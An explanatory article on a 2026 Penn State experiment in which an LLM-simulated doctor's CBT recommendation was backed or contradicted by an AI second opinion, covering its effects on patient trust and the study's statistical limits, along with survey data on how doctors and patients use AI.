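# How an AI Second Opinion Changes Patients' Trust in Their Doctor: The 2026 Penn State Experiment and the Evidence Around It

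## What is an AI second opinion, and what does it mean to trust a doctor?

In July 2026 Penn State University announced an experiment on how an AI system's verdict changes how patients see their doctor. Cheng Chen of Oregon State University ran it with Yuan Sun, Mengqi Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, and they published their paper in the June/July issue of the *International Journal of Human-Computer Studies*. In *When AI Disagrees*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) report that people found the doctor's recommendation more believable when the AI agreed with it, but that disagreement made them less sure of the medical question, which in turn lowered their trust in the doctor.

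Dr. Alex was a simulated doctor, a chatbot playing a human one. It ran on a large language model, a program that learns from an enormous body of text to predict which words come next. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all run on such models. A model instructed to speak as a doctor can ask about a person's problems and base its next question on the answer, without a script.

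Dr. Alex talked with participants about stress in their daily lives and recommended cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), a structured talking treatment that works on the links between thoughts, feelings and behavior. For example, someone who lies awake because a manager sent a curt email would learn to write down the thought behind the worry ("I am about to be fired"), weigh the evidence for and against it, and try a different response, such as asking the manager what the email meant. Whether CBT suits a given person is a matter of judgement, and there is more room for honest disagreement about it than about whether a bone is broken.

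### The second opinion, with and without a machine

In Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors*, Sundar says that when doctors used to tell patients they were welcome to get a second opinion, they meant "go to another doctor". The patient made an appointment, brought their scans and letters, perhaps had another examination, and then had two views to compare. The North Carolina Medical Society, a doctors' association, says a second doctor can catch what the first missed through bias, haste or error, and that the diagnosis or treatment changes significantly in a substantial share of cases, especially in cancer care, orthopedics and neurology.

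From here on, "AI second opinion" means an AI system's judgement on a recommendation a doctor has already made, given to the patient in the same consultation. It takes minutes, whereas a second opinion from another doctor could take weeks. The doctor, rather than the patient, chooses the AI system and usually supplies the facts it works from. The patient also hears the AI's judgement while the doctor is still there, which seldom happened when the second opinion came from another doctor.

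The patient also has less information for judging an AI than for judging another doctor. The patient can consider the other doctor's specialty, years of practice and manner, and the doctor will answer questions about why the two opinions differ. Software may offer little more than a name and a conclusion.

Patients may also draw conclusions about a doctor from the request for a second opinion. The North Carolina Medical Society argues that a physician who encourages one shows confidence and puts the patient's understanding first, and that this builds trust. This is a professional body's view of human second opinions, and it may not apply to AI. A doctor who sends a patient to a colleague gives up some pride and may lose the patient, while asking software involves almost no sacrifice. Patients could see it as diligence or as a way of getting out of work.

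### Who asks the AI?

People use the phrase "AI second opinion" loosely. Chen and colleagues begin their abstract with the growing habit among people in general of turning to AI tools for second opinions, but their experiment concerns a doctor who does so. *Does Consulting AI for a Second Opinion Undermine Patients' Trust* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), an earlier conference version of the work, addresses the narrower case of doctors, who can now consult an AI system during a patient's visit and may find that its opinion differs from theirs. A doctor asking an AI in front of the patient, a patient asking a chatbot at home and an AI running unseen in the clinic's software are different situations, and we may learn little about one from evidence about another.

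When a doctor consults an AI in front of a patient, the patient can hear both the AI's opinion and the doctor's response to it. The best recent source on how common this might be is the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which questioned 1,692 US physicians in January and early February. About 72% had brought at least one AI application into their practice, up from 48% in 2024. (The survey's headline figure of 81% also counts physicians who were unsure which AI tools their practice offers.) Most of that use has little to do with second opinions. The most common application, at 39%, was summarizing medical research and standards of care. Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024, and that figure includes doctors who check an idea with the software after the patient has gone home. The share who do so with the patient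 listening must be smaller, but it may grow, since 45% of physicians who thought assistive diagnosis relevant to their work were already using it or expected to within the year.

Whether the AI or the doctor judges first also matters. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a Gallup poll in which over half of US adults were comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if a clinician could review and override them. An AI second opinion reverses that order, with the AI checking a judgment the doctor has already made, so patients who are comfortable with AI decisions under a doctor's review may not want an AI reviewing their doctor's decisions.

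A patient who asks a chatbot alone gets an answer with no doctor present to explain, correct or accept it. This is now common. KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, found in May that 29% of US adults use AI tools for health information or advice at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. In KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), 32% had done so at least once in the past year. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 adults in June and found that 34% ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. The three figures are close although the questions differ, which suggests that most people who have tried this keep doing it.

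Much of this use happens before a doctor is involved. A quarter of the adults Kikuchi and colleagues surveyed use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms, and 15% use them to decide whether to see a doctor. West Health, a nonprofit concerned with aging and the cost of care, describes a smaller group who turn to AI instead of a provider. The use closest to a second opinion is learning more about a doctor's diagnosis, which 22% do with a chatbot. This can include both looking up an unfamiliar term and hoping to find that the doctor is wrong.

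Doctors are divided about patients using AI for second opinions. In the AMA survey, 40% would never or rarely want patients to do this for a diagnosis or treatment plan, and 37% would sometimes or definitely want it. Many more, 68%, are in favor of patients using AI for questions about medications and side effects.

When doctors use AI in the background to draft visit notes, summarize charts or suggest replies to messages, patients get no AI opinion to weigh. In the AMA survey, 28% to 30% of physicians used AI for each of three kinds of work: discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes; billing and visit documentation; and chart summaries. Patients may never learn of this use, though in Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026), 72% of adults said it is extremely or very important that a provider tells them when AI plays a part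 in their care. The issue here is disclosure. A patient who later learns that software wrote the care plan may feel deceived, but has not seen AI contradict the doctor.

AI used in the background can become a second opinion during a single visit. Suppose software marks a faint shadow on a scan and the radiologist dismisses it. If the radiologist then tells the patient that the scan looks clear but the software flagged a possible problem, the patient has received an AI second opinion. Otherwise, the AI has stayed in the background.

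### What patients trust when they trust a doctor

*Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Pasquini, 2026) reports that 47% of Americans think AI will make the relationship between patients and doctors worse, while 10% think it will make it better. Physicians in the AMA survey lean slightly the other way, with more expecting AI to help the relationship than harm it, although they rate it among the areas where AI will help least. These forecasts don't specify what about the relationship would get worse.

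Chen and colleagues divide trust in a doctor into three kinds. Cognitive trust is the belief that the doctor is competent. Affective trust is feeling safe with the doctor and sensing that they care what happens to you. Behavioral trust is willingness to act on the doctor's advice, such as by filling a prescription or going to therapy. These often go together, but a patient can have one without the others. For example, a patient may think a surgeon is brilliant but dread every appointment, or love their family doctor but check each new prescription with a pharmacist.

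Researchers have to separate trust from three impressions that are more closely tied to the consultation itself. Recommendation credibility is how believable the patient finds a particular piece of advice. A patient can trust a doctor very much and still find something the doctor says hard to believe. Perceived medical uncertainty is how unsure the patient feels about what is wrong or which treatment is right. A patient can feel this uncertainty and still find the advice credible. For example, if a doctor says that a cough is probably a virus, that nobody can be certain yet, and that it is sensible to wait three days, the patient may believe the advice entirely and remain quite unsure about the cough. Perceived laziness is the impression that the doctor is avoiding effort, for example by leaving the thinking to a machine. It concerns character more than skill, so a patient may well suspect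 an able doctor of it.

Research has linked patients' trust in their clinician to how satisfied they are, how closely they follow treatment and how their health turns out. These links can run in both directions, since a patient who recovers has good reason to trust the doctor, but trust probably also affects whether people take their medication. The North Carolina Medical Society says that trust and respect strengthen the working relationship between doctor and patient, and with it the patient's adherence to treatment.

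Doctors also depend on patients for facts that no test will show, such as how much they drink or whether they have stopped taking their tablets. People share such things more readily with someone they feel safe with. Patients now also hold back their use of AI. In the AMA survey, 30% of physicians believed that most of their patients were probably using AI, but only 8% said that most of their patients disclosed it, and 29% had never had a patient mention it. Some patients may stay silent out of shame or distrust, and others may simply not have been asked.

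### The vocabulary of the experiments

Surveys like these record what people report about themselves. To find out whether an AI's verdict *changes* how a patient sees a doctor, researchers need to control who hears which verdict. They do this through random assignment, which means that chance decides which participant gets which treatment. For example, a running club might want to know whether a new shoe makes people faster. If members choose for themselves, the keenest runners, who were already faster, will buy the new shoe. If a coin toss decides who wears it, both groups will have roughly the same mix of keen and lazy runners, and a clear difference in times probably comes from the shoe. This works better with larger groups, because with only six runners a coin can easily put all the fast ones on one side.

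A mediator is a step through which a cause has its effect. Rain makes buses late largely by slowing traffic, so slow traffic is the mediator. If rain slows traffic by 5 kilometers an hour, and each kilometer an hour lost adds a minute to the journey, then slower traffic accounts for 5 × 1 = 5 minutes of delay. If the bus arrives eight minutes late, the other three minutes came about in some other way, perhaps because passengers boarded more slowly. When researchers propose that AI disagreement lowers trust by making patients uncertain, they are treating uncertainty as the mediator.

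A moderator is a condition that makes an effect stronger or weaker. For example, rain may delay a bus by eight minutes because it slows traffic, but by only one minute if the road has a bus lane. The lane is a moderator because it changes the size of the delay without being part of how rain causes it. Chen and colleagues treat anthropomorphism, or how much the simulated doctor seemed like a person to the participant, as a moderator. Another possible moderator is a person's belief in the machine heuristic, the rule of thumb that machines are more accurate, objective and precise than people.

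Much of the other research on doctors and AI relies on vignette experiments, in which people read about a situation, imagine being in it and answer questions. To study tipping, for example, a researcher might ask people to imagine a waiter who brings the wrong dish. Half of them, chosen at random, read that the waiter apologized, the other half read that he shrugged, and everyone then says what tip they would leave. The method is cheap, and everyone in a group reads about exactly the same waiter, but they only imagine the meal and don't pay the tip. Participants in the Penn State experiment talked with Dr. Alex about stresses in their own lives, which brings them closer to being patients than people who read a vignette, though Dr. Alex was a machine.

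## What did the Penn State researchers do, and what did they find?

The researchers wanted to learn how an AI's verdict changes a patient's view of a doctor, so they needed many consultations that differed in the verdict and in little else. Penn State explains that it would be impractical to recruit physicians who all kept the same clinical habits and way of talking while seeing tens or hundreds of people. The researchers therefore instructed a chatbot to play the doctor.

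### The session from start to finish

The 135 participants, all US adults, each talked with Dr. Alex online. Nothing in the published descriptions suggests that the researchers looked for people who already had a diagnosis or a referral, so the "patients" in this experiment were research participants who brought their own everyday problems.

Dr. Alex helped the participant identify and discuss their daily stresses, then gave a brief CBT-style therapy session and concluded that CBT suited the participant.

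Dr. Alex gave every participant the same recommendation, although the conversations varied with each person's worries. If Dr. Alex had advised therapy for one person and sleeping pills for another, some of the difference in how they saw the doctor would have come from their feelings about pills. Participants had also just tried a little of the treatment, so they could compare an AI's opinion of it with their own experience.

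At the end of the consultation, Dr. Alex offered to ask an AI assistant called CareBot for a second opinion, and CareBot either agreed or disagreed with the recommendation. The researchers varied this step using what Chen and colleagues call message manipulation, which means changing one message and keeping the rest of the encounter the same.

Neither the journal abstract nor the university's release describes how the researchers decided who would hear which verdict, although random assignment is standard in an experiment like this.

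Participants then answered questions about the recommendation, their impressions of the doctor and their trust. They answered at the end of the session, so "behavioral trust" here means only a stated willingness to follow the advice, not that anyone started CBT.

### What the published summaries leave out

Neither the abstract nor the release specifies how many groups there were, how many people were in each, whether one group had no AI second opinion, which language model played Dr. Alex, what CareBot said, which rating scales the researchers used, or how large the effects were.

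Without effect sizes, readers can tell the direction of each result but not its size. If participants rated their uncertainty from 1 to 7, "AI disagreement increased uncertainty" could mean a rise from 3.0 to either 3.3 or 5.0. A doctor could probably ignore the smaller rise, but the larger one would change the rest of the conversation.

CareBot's wording matters nearly as much. If an assistant says only that CBT is unsuitable for this patient, any doubt this causes depends on how much authority the patient gives to the machine. The assistant might instead say that the patient mentioned chest pains, and that somebody should look into them before attributing them to stress. This gives a reason that the patient can weigh and the doctor can answer.

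It is also unclear whether participants could refuse the second opinion. Penn State calls it an "option" but does not mention anyone turning it down. If people could decline, those who accepted may have been unusually fond of AI or already unsure about Dr. Alex, and the results would describe only those people, not all 135 participants. This would not be a problem if CareBot gave its opinion regardless of how participants answered.

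Finally, the release doesn't include what the researchers told participants about who or what Dr. Alex was. In it, participants "think a 'human' doctor" is consulting an AI system, with "human" in quotation marks.

### AI agreement made the advice more believable and the doctor lazier

When CareBot agreed with Dr. Alex, participants found the recommendation more credible but also thought the doctor was lazier, so Chen and colleagues call the effects of agreement mixed.

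The gain in credibility was for the advice rather than the doctor, although Sundar speaks more loosely of "doctor credibility" in the release. Similarly, a driver may become surer that the brakes need replacing because the garage's computer shows the same fault, but think no better of the mechanic, and may even wonder whether the mechanic is needed.

Presumably, higher credibility would raise trust and higher perceived laziness would lower it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI agreement raises credibility by 0.6 points and each point of credibility adds 0.5 points of trust, for a gain of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Suppose it also raises perceived laziness by 0.5 points and each point of laziness lowers trust by 0.4 points, for a loss of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Trust would rise by only 0.1, and a researcher who measured only trust might conclude that agreement hardly matters, even though it changed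 both impressions quite a lot.

In their abstract, Chen and colleagues report no overall change in trust after the AI agreed with the doctor. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an AI's backing makes patients trust their doctor more.

### AI disagreement made patients less sure, and then less trusting

When CareBot disagreed with Dr. Alex, participants felt more medical uncertainty, and this uncertainty (the mediator) in turn reduced their trust in the doctor. Participants could lose trust because they became less sure about the medical question, even if they had not decided that CareBot was right and Dr. Alex was wrong.

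Chen and colleagues found that changes in uncertainty, laziness and credibility went together with cognitive, affective and behavioral trust. The abstract does not link each impression to a specific kind of trust, so we can't tell whether an uncertain participant mainly doubted Dr. Alex's competence, felt less safe, or became less willing to try CBT. A doctor would need to respond differently to each. A patient who doubts the doctor's competence may want to hear the reasoning behind the advice, while one who feels less safe may first need reassurance that the doctor is still paying attention.

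According to Penn State, disagreement raised uncertainty most among people who believed in the machine heuristic. This finding appears only in the release, without a figure, and Penn State does not claim that the same belief made AI agreement more persuasive.

### The effects depended on how human the doctor seemed

More than half of the 135 participants saw the chatbot, Dr. Alex, as human-like. Chen and colleagues report that when Dr. Alex seemed more human-like, an AI second opinion that disagreed increased medical uncertainty, while one that agreed increased both perceived laziness and the credibility of the recommendation.

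The abstract first presents these same three effects without any condition, while Penn State reports that they occurred *only* when the doctor seemed more human-like. Both descriptions can be true. Suppose disagreement raises uncertainty by one point among people who find Dr. Alex human-like and has no effect on anyone else. If 60% of participants are in the first group, the average effect is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 points. A researcher would correctly report that disagreement raised uncertainty in the sample as a whole, even though it had no effect on 40% of participants.

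The researchers found the effects among participants who saw Dr. Alex as human-like and did not find them among the others, who numbered fewer than 68. That wording is safer than saying the effects occurred "only" in the first group, because it is much harder to show that an effect is absent than to show that it exists, especially in such a small group.

### Which verdict made the doctor seem lazy?

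The accounts of the experiment contradict each other about whether AI agreement or disagreement made the doctor seem lazier. The journal abstract reports that agreement did, while the release, which the Media Effects Research Lab at Penn State lists under July 16, 2026, reports that disagreement did. The table compares these two accounts with the abstract of the 2025 conference paper.

| Outcome | Chen and colleagues, 2025 conference abstract | Chen and colleagues, 2026 journal abstract | Penn State, July 2026 release |
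| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation credibility | Not mentioned | Agreement raised it | Agreement raised it |
| Perceived laziness | **Agreement** raised it | **Agreement** raised it | **Disagreement** raised it |
| Perceived medical uncertainty | Disagreement raised it | Disagreement raised it | Disagreement raised it |
| Doctor's professional autonomy | Disagreement lowered it | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
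| Trust in the doctor | No separate result | Disagreement lowered it, through uncertainty | Disagreement "may shake" it |
| Role of perceived human-likeness | Results apply when the doctor seemed human-like | Results given in general and for a more human-like doctor | Effects occurred only when the doctor seemed more human-like |
| Role of belief in machine accuracy | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Made the effect of disagreement on uncertainty stronger |

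The release's version has since spread. On November 22, 2026, the medical digest 2 Minute Medicine published *In online experiment, AI disagreement increased perceived laziness and uncertainty* (Shannon, 2026), whose headline attributes the perceived laziness to disagreement.

The journal abstract is a better guide than the press release because it is the researchers' own summary of their paper, while the release retells the study for the public. The abstract links agreement with laziness twice, once as a general result and once for participants who found the doctor human-like. This is unlikely to be a mistake, since the abstract says agreement has "mixed effects" on the grounds that it makes the advice more believable but the doctor seem lazier. Chen and colleagues had also reported the link between agreement and laziness a year earlier. The release gives a simpler account, in which agreement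 helps the doctor and disagreement hurts, and someone simplifying the findings could easily have linked laziness to disagreement by mistake.

There is some evidence the other way. Sundar, one of the four researchers, suggests in the release that a doctor can reduce perceived laziness by explaining why the AI disagreed. That advice makes more sense if disagreement contributes to the perception, though he may have meant only that an active response makes any doctor look less lazy. Shannon may also have worked from the journal version, not just the release, and still attributed the laziness to disagreement. The digest's headline uses the journal abstract's term, "LLM-simulated doctor", while the release uses "AI-simulated doctor".

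Both accounts could be true if the experiment had a third group that heard no AI second opinion. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that this group rated the doctor's laziness at 2.5 out of 7, while those who heard the AI disagree with the doctor rated it at 3.0 and those who heard it agree rated it at 3.5. Either verdict would then have made the doctor seem lazier than no second opinion did, and each account would have left out half of the result.

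With only two groups, this explanation doesn't work. If the laziness ratings were 3.5 after agreement and 3.0 after disagreement, "agreement raised laziness" and "disagreement lowered laziness" would describe the same difference, and the release would have its direction backwards.

The wording of the journal abstract fits two groups somewhat better than three. It describes impressions of credibility and laziness as rising only with agreement, and uncertainty only with disagreement. Researchers would write this if they were comparing the two verdicts with each other and naming whichever came out higher. Three groups could produce the same pattern, though, so this is only a hint.

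Having only two groups also limits what the other results can show. For example, recommendation credibility was higher when CareBot agreed with the doctor than when it disagreed, but the experiment cannot show whether agreement raised credibility or disagreement lowered it. A doctor deciding whether to consult an AI would want to know which, because the alternative is usually no second opinion. That comparison requires a group that receives no second opinion.

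So AI agreement probably made Dr. Alex seem lazier, and disagreement may have too. A doctor who knew only the release would expect trouble when the AI disagrees but none when it agrees. According to the journal abstract, however, a patient who hears the AI agree may believe the advice more but still think less of the doctor's effort.

### What changed between the conference paper and the journal article

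The conference paper is very probably another report of the same experiment, since both versions have the same four researchers, the same number of participants and the same kind of consultation with a chatbot doctor. Their agreement about laziness makes a clerical error less likely, but it does not show that the result would appear again with new participants.

The two abstracts also differ in which results they include. In the 2025 conference abstract, Chen and colleagues reported that when participants saw the doctor as human-like, AI disagreement reduced the doctor's perceived professional autonomy, or roughly how far the doctor seemed to be acting on their own judgement. The journal abstract omits this result and includes recommendation credibility, which the conference abstract does not mention, as one of the main findings. The researchers may have cut the autonomy result for space,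 or it may have weakened when they reanalyzed the data. Until the reason is clear, it deserves less weight than the results that appear in both abstracts.

If it holds, it would explain something that laziness does not. Suppose a chef checks the evening's menu with a recipe app in front of the diners. If the app approves every dish, the diners may wonder why the chef needed to check, or whether the chef did much of the work. If the app recommends changing the fish, they may wonder whether the chef or the app is in charge. Both abstracts call the wider subject "agency negotiation", meaning who makes the decisions when a doctor, a patient and an AI system all take part in a consultation.

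## How much can an experiment with 135 people and a chatbot doctor show?

With 135 participants, the Penn State researchers had a good chance of detecting a fairly large effect of CareBot's verdict but could easily have missed a small one. Their finding that the effects depended on how human the doctor seemed is much shakier, because it takes far more people to show that a verdict affects some patients differently from others.

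### How large an effect could the researchers detect?

Two groups of people will almost never give exactly the same average answer, even if researchers treat them identically, because chance will put a few more worriers in one of them. Researchers measure such differences in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person's answer lies from the average. With n people in each group, chance typically shifts the difference between the two averages by about √(2/n) standard deviations, which statisticians call the standard error. With 67 people in each group, the standard error is √(2/67) ≈ 0.17 standard deviations.

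Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, because chance alone would produce one that large only 5% of the time. If the true effect is exactly 1.96 standard errors, researchers will miss it half the time, because the measured difference will fall below the threshold by chance. To have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect, they need a true effect 0.84 standard errors larger, or 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. With n people in each of two groups, one standard error is about √(2/n) standard deviations, so the smallest effect they can detect with 80% power is about 2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations.

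If half of the 135 participants heard CareBot agree and half heard it disagree, each group had about 67 people, and the smallest detectable effect was 2.8 × √(2/67) = 0.48 standard deviations. If there were three groups of 45, one of which heard no second opinion, the smallest detectable difference between any two groups was 0.59 standard deviations.

An earlier experiment from the same lab helps convert this into rating points. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Do You Feel Special When an AI Doctor Remembers You?*, had 212 people chat with a scripted chatbot, also called Dr. Alex, about their risk from Covid-19. Participants' ratings of how willing they were to follow the doctor's advice had a standard deviation of 1.26 points. With a similar spread on that scale, the smallest shift the 2026 experiment could reliably detect would be about 0.6 points with two groups, or 0.7 with three.

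Some real differences in this field are smaller. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants rated the trustworthiness of accurate AI answers to medical questions at 4.26 on average and doctors' answers at 3.85, a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations. Researchers would detect an effect of that size about two times in three with 67 people in each group, and about half the time with 45.

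Small experiments also tend to exaggerate the effects they find. Suppose AI disagreement actually raises uncertainty by 0.2 standard deviations. With 67 people in each group, the difference must reach about 0.34 standard deviations (1.96 times the standard error of 0.17) to be statistically significant, so any significant result in the right direction would overstate the true effect by at least 70%. A team repeating the experiment should therefore expect smaller effects than the original.

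The researchers measured at least seven outcomes, which adds some risk of false positives: credibility, laziness, uncertainty, professional autonomy and three kinds of trust. If none of these changed and the seven tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95⁷, or 30%. The true chance is lower because the tests aren't independent, since someone who thinks a doctor is lazy will probably also trust that doctor less. It is lower still if the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

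The effect of disagreement on uncertainty is the easiest of the main results to believe, because we would expect people who hear two opinions clash to feel less sure than people who hear them agree. There is more reason to doubt the effect on credibility. *Is AI Agreement Reassuring?*, a test with 415 people, found that advertising 90% agreement with AI did not make a doctor's online profile more credible overall. However, reading a profile before a first visit is quite different from hearing a verdict on one's own treatment.

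### Do the effects depend on how human the doctor seems?

To show that CareBot's verdict matters only when the doctor seems human-like, researchers have to compare its effect among people who found Dr. Alex human-like with its effect among everyone else. If the two groups are the same size, each effect is estimated from half the sample, which multiplies its standard error by √2. Subtracting one effect from the other multiplies the standard error by √2 again. The difference between the two effects must therefore be twice as large as an effect in the whole sample for researchers to detect it as reliably.

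| Smallest effect detectable with 80% power, in standard deviations | Two groups of 67 | Two of three groups of 45 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect of the AI's verdict, all participants | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Effect within one half of the participants | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Difference in effect between the two halves | 0.97 | 1.18 |

The same doubling appears if researchers use the full range of human-likeness ratings rather than two halves, and compare people one standard deviation above the average rating with people one standard deviation below it. To detect a difference in effect of 0.48, they would need four times as many participants, or about 540.

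An effect that is significant in one half of the sample but not the other is weak evidence that the halves differ. Suppose AI disagreement raises people's uncertainty by 0.48 standard deviations, however human they find the doctor. The researchers would then have about a 50% chance of a significant result in each half. In about 50% of such experiments (2 × 0.5 × 0.5), the effect would be significant in exactly one half, which would seem to show that it depends on human-likeness when it does not.

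A real example comes from the 2021 experiment, in which Chen and colleagues introduced their chatbot as a human doctor, an AI doctor or a human doctor assisted by AI. They tested whether patients found it intrusive when the doctor remembered their details, and so became less willing to follow the advice. They estimated that this chain of effects differed by 0.30 between the AI-assisted doctor and the AI doctor (plausible range 0.02 to 0.68), and by 0.26 between the human doctor and the AI doctor (plausible range −0.03 to 0.60). They counted only the first difference as significant and suggested a reason why, but 0.30 and 0.26 are so close that there was hardly anything to explain.

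The timing of the ratings is a separate problem. Participants answered questions after the session, so they probably rated how human Dr. Alex seemed after hearing CareBot's verdict, which may have changed their ratings. For example, some people might decide that a doctor corrected by software must be software too.

To see how this could mislead, imagine two groups of 60, each with 30 calm people who rate their uncertainty at 2 and 30 worriers who rate it at 4. CareBot's verdict changes nobody's uncertainty. In the group where CareBot agrees with Dr. Alex, 15 calm people and 15 worriers find the doctor human-like, and their average uncertainty is 3. In the group where it disagrees, only 5 calm people find him human-like, along with 15 worriers, so the average is (5 × 2 + 15 × 4) / 20 = 3.5. Disagreement seems to raise uncertainty by half a point among people who find the doctor human-like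 and to lower it slightly among the others, from 3 to 2.75. Both differences arise only because disagreement changed how ten calm people saw the doctor, which put them in the other category.

Sorting people by what they perceived can change real results too. In the 2021 experiment, Chen and colleagues tested whether the effect of a doctor remembering the patient depended on the kind of doctor. They analyzed their data both by the kind of doctor they had assigned and by the kind participants thought they had met. For willingness to follow advice, the p-value (the chance of a pattern at least this strong if there were no real effect) fell from .09 with the assigned kind to .036 with the perceived kind. For intrusiveness, it rose from .09 to .29.

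Even if participants had rated Dr. Alex before CareBot appeared, other explanations would remain. Those who skimmed the conversation might have found Dr. Alex mechanical and also taken little notice of CareBot, in which case their inattention would explain both reactions. The best remedy is to build two versions of Dr. Alex, one more natural and one more mechanical, and randomly assign each participant to one of them.

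The researchers' explanation makes sense. Laziness is a criticism people make of a person, which would explain why the participants who saw Dr. Alex as more of a person were the ones who made it. The idea is worth testing in a larger experiment, but the data from this one are too limited to establish it.

### Does uncertainty cause the loss of trust?

The other delicate claim is that AI disagreement lowers trust *through* uncertainty. Suppose disagreement raises uncertainty by 0.8 points, and participants who are one point more uncertain report 0.5 points less trust. The loss of trust through uncertainty would then be 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 points.

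Only the 0.8 comes from the experiment itself. If participants were randomly assigned to hear CareBot disagree, a difference in uncertainty between the groups probably comes from its verdict. The 0.5 comes from comparing people whose uncertainty was not randomly assigned, and some of the reasons they differ may also affect trust directly. For example, someone who once had a bad experience of therapy may doubt that CBT is right for them and also distrust anyone who recommends it. If such people account for 0.3 of the 0.5, the loss of trust through uncertainty is only 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 points.

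Lower trust could also cause uncertainty. A participant might lose faith in Dr. Alex when CareBot objects, and then feel unsure about the treatment because the person recommending it no longer seems reliable. Participants reported both feelings in the same questionnaire, so their answers can't show which came first. Even with 13,500 people, the researchers could measure the link between uncertainty and trust very precisely and still not know what causes it.

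The same goes for laziness and credibility. Chen and colleagues are careful to write in one part of their abstract that the changes in perception "were associated with" trust, but they are less careful when they write that disagreement increased uncertainty and "subsequently reduced" trust. If participants who heard CareBot disagree trusted Dr. Alex less on average than those who heard it agree, then CareBot's verdict did affect trust, but the claim that it did so by increasing uncertainty needs more support.

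Researchers could test whether uncertainty affects trust by changing uncertainty directly. After CareBot disagreed with the doctor, half of the participants could hear that the treatment is cheap to try and easy to stop, while the other half heard an equally long message about appointment times. If the first group felt surer and also trusted the doctor more, uncertainty would be a much more likely cause.

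### A chatbot playing the doctor

Using a chatbot kept the doctor consistent across participants. If twenty physicians had each seen seven participants, people's reactions to CareBot's verdict would have been hard to separate from their reactions to the individual physicians, some of whom would have defended their advice more warmly than others. A fixed script would also have been consistent, but it could not have responded to a participant who was worried about a sick parent.

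The therapy may also have been poorly tailored to each participant. Dolan (2026), in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, reports that chatbots showed a great deal of empathy in live CBT sessions but struggled to adapt particular techniques to the individual. If Dr. Alex had the same weakness, participants met a warm doctor who offered rather generic therapy, and CareBot's doubts about whether it suited them may have seemed reasonable.

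Some participants may never have thought of Dr. Alex as a doctor at all, which is a more basic problem. More than half found it human-like, but they could have done so without believing it was human. In the 2021 experiment, Chen and colleagues presented one version of Dr. Alex as a human doctor with a medical degree from the University of Pittsburgh and a board certification in lung medicine, yet 54 of the 69 people who talked to this version thought it was an AI. The researchers suspected that its replies, which always came after two seconds, were too fast for a person, and that its advice was too repetitive. The newer Dr. Alex uses a language model, which can vary its wording far better than a script, but it may still answer too quickly to seem human.

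Participants who thought Dr. Alex was software were judging one AI that another AI had endorsed or corrected. When two weather apps disagree, we become less sure of the forecast, but we don't think either app is lazy. Beliefs about who is speaking can also change how empathetic the words seem. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* describes an experiment with 84 graduate students in clinical psychology, in which AI-written therapy lost its advantage in empathy ratings once people learned that AI had written it.

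Most recent methodological work on language models in experiments concerns a different use, in which the model replaces the human participants. The results are discouraging. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) notes that models' answers match people's in a range of experiments, but shows that different models can answer very differently. For *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), researchers rebuilt published experiments from start to finish, ran language models through them and found that the models fell short of human behavior in specific ways. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) discusses work in which the same written description of a participant led to different patterns of answers in different models. Only one model gave answers that fit the simple expectation that the wording of a choice sways economists less than laypeople.

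The Penn State experiment avoids the main problem because real people answered its questions. But its doctor was played by one model with one set of instructions, and if models differ this much when they play a participant, they may also differ when they play a doctor. One model might produce a brisk Dr. Alex and another an apologetic one, and patients might forgive one more readily than the other for being contradicted. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) presents a tool for running experiments of this kind, so another team could repeat the session with several models fairly easily.

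A language model can also bias the comparison between the groups. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) argues that an experiment simulated with language models is really an observational study, in which the researcher observes differences without controlling what produced them. A simulated doctor could cause a similar problem. If Dr. Alex's instructions mentioned from the start that CareBot would disagree, the model might have hedged its advice throughout, and Dr. Alex would have behaved differently in the two groups before CareBot appeared. If the model was free to improvise its reply to CareBot's verdict, it may have conceded in some conversations and defended its advice in others, and participants would have been reacting to that as well. The researchers could check for both problems by comparing the transcripts.

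### One session about everyday stress

The experiment covered one online conversation about daily stress with a doctor the participants had never met. A patient who has seen the same doctor for ten years has a lot of other evidence about that doctor's skill and effort, so one objection from a machine should count for less. But such a patient may also be more hurt to find the doctor consulting software, and the experiment can't show which reaction is more common.

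The experiment also can't show how patients respond to repeated AI second opinions. A patient who hears the AI agree at every appointment might stop noticing it or start to question the need for a doctor. The lab has run longer studies before. In one, run in September 2020 and published in 2021, 223 of 295 people came back about ten days later for a second consultation with Dr. Alex, for a total payment of one dollar.

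The advice in the experiment carried little risk. Someone who tries CBT for everyday stress and finds it useless loses some time and perhaps some money, much less than a person may lose by wrongly declining a biopsy. The stakes also affect how people treat AI advice. The American Marketing Association's *Patients trust AI more when the news is bad* describes five studies in which people were more reluctant to follow an AI's recommendation over a human's when the result was good than when it was worrying. If the same holds for second opinions, an AI that disagrees about a possible cancer could unsettle a patient more than CareBot did. This is a guess, because the studies tested AI systems that gave the diagnosis themselves.

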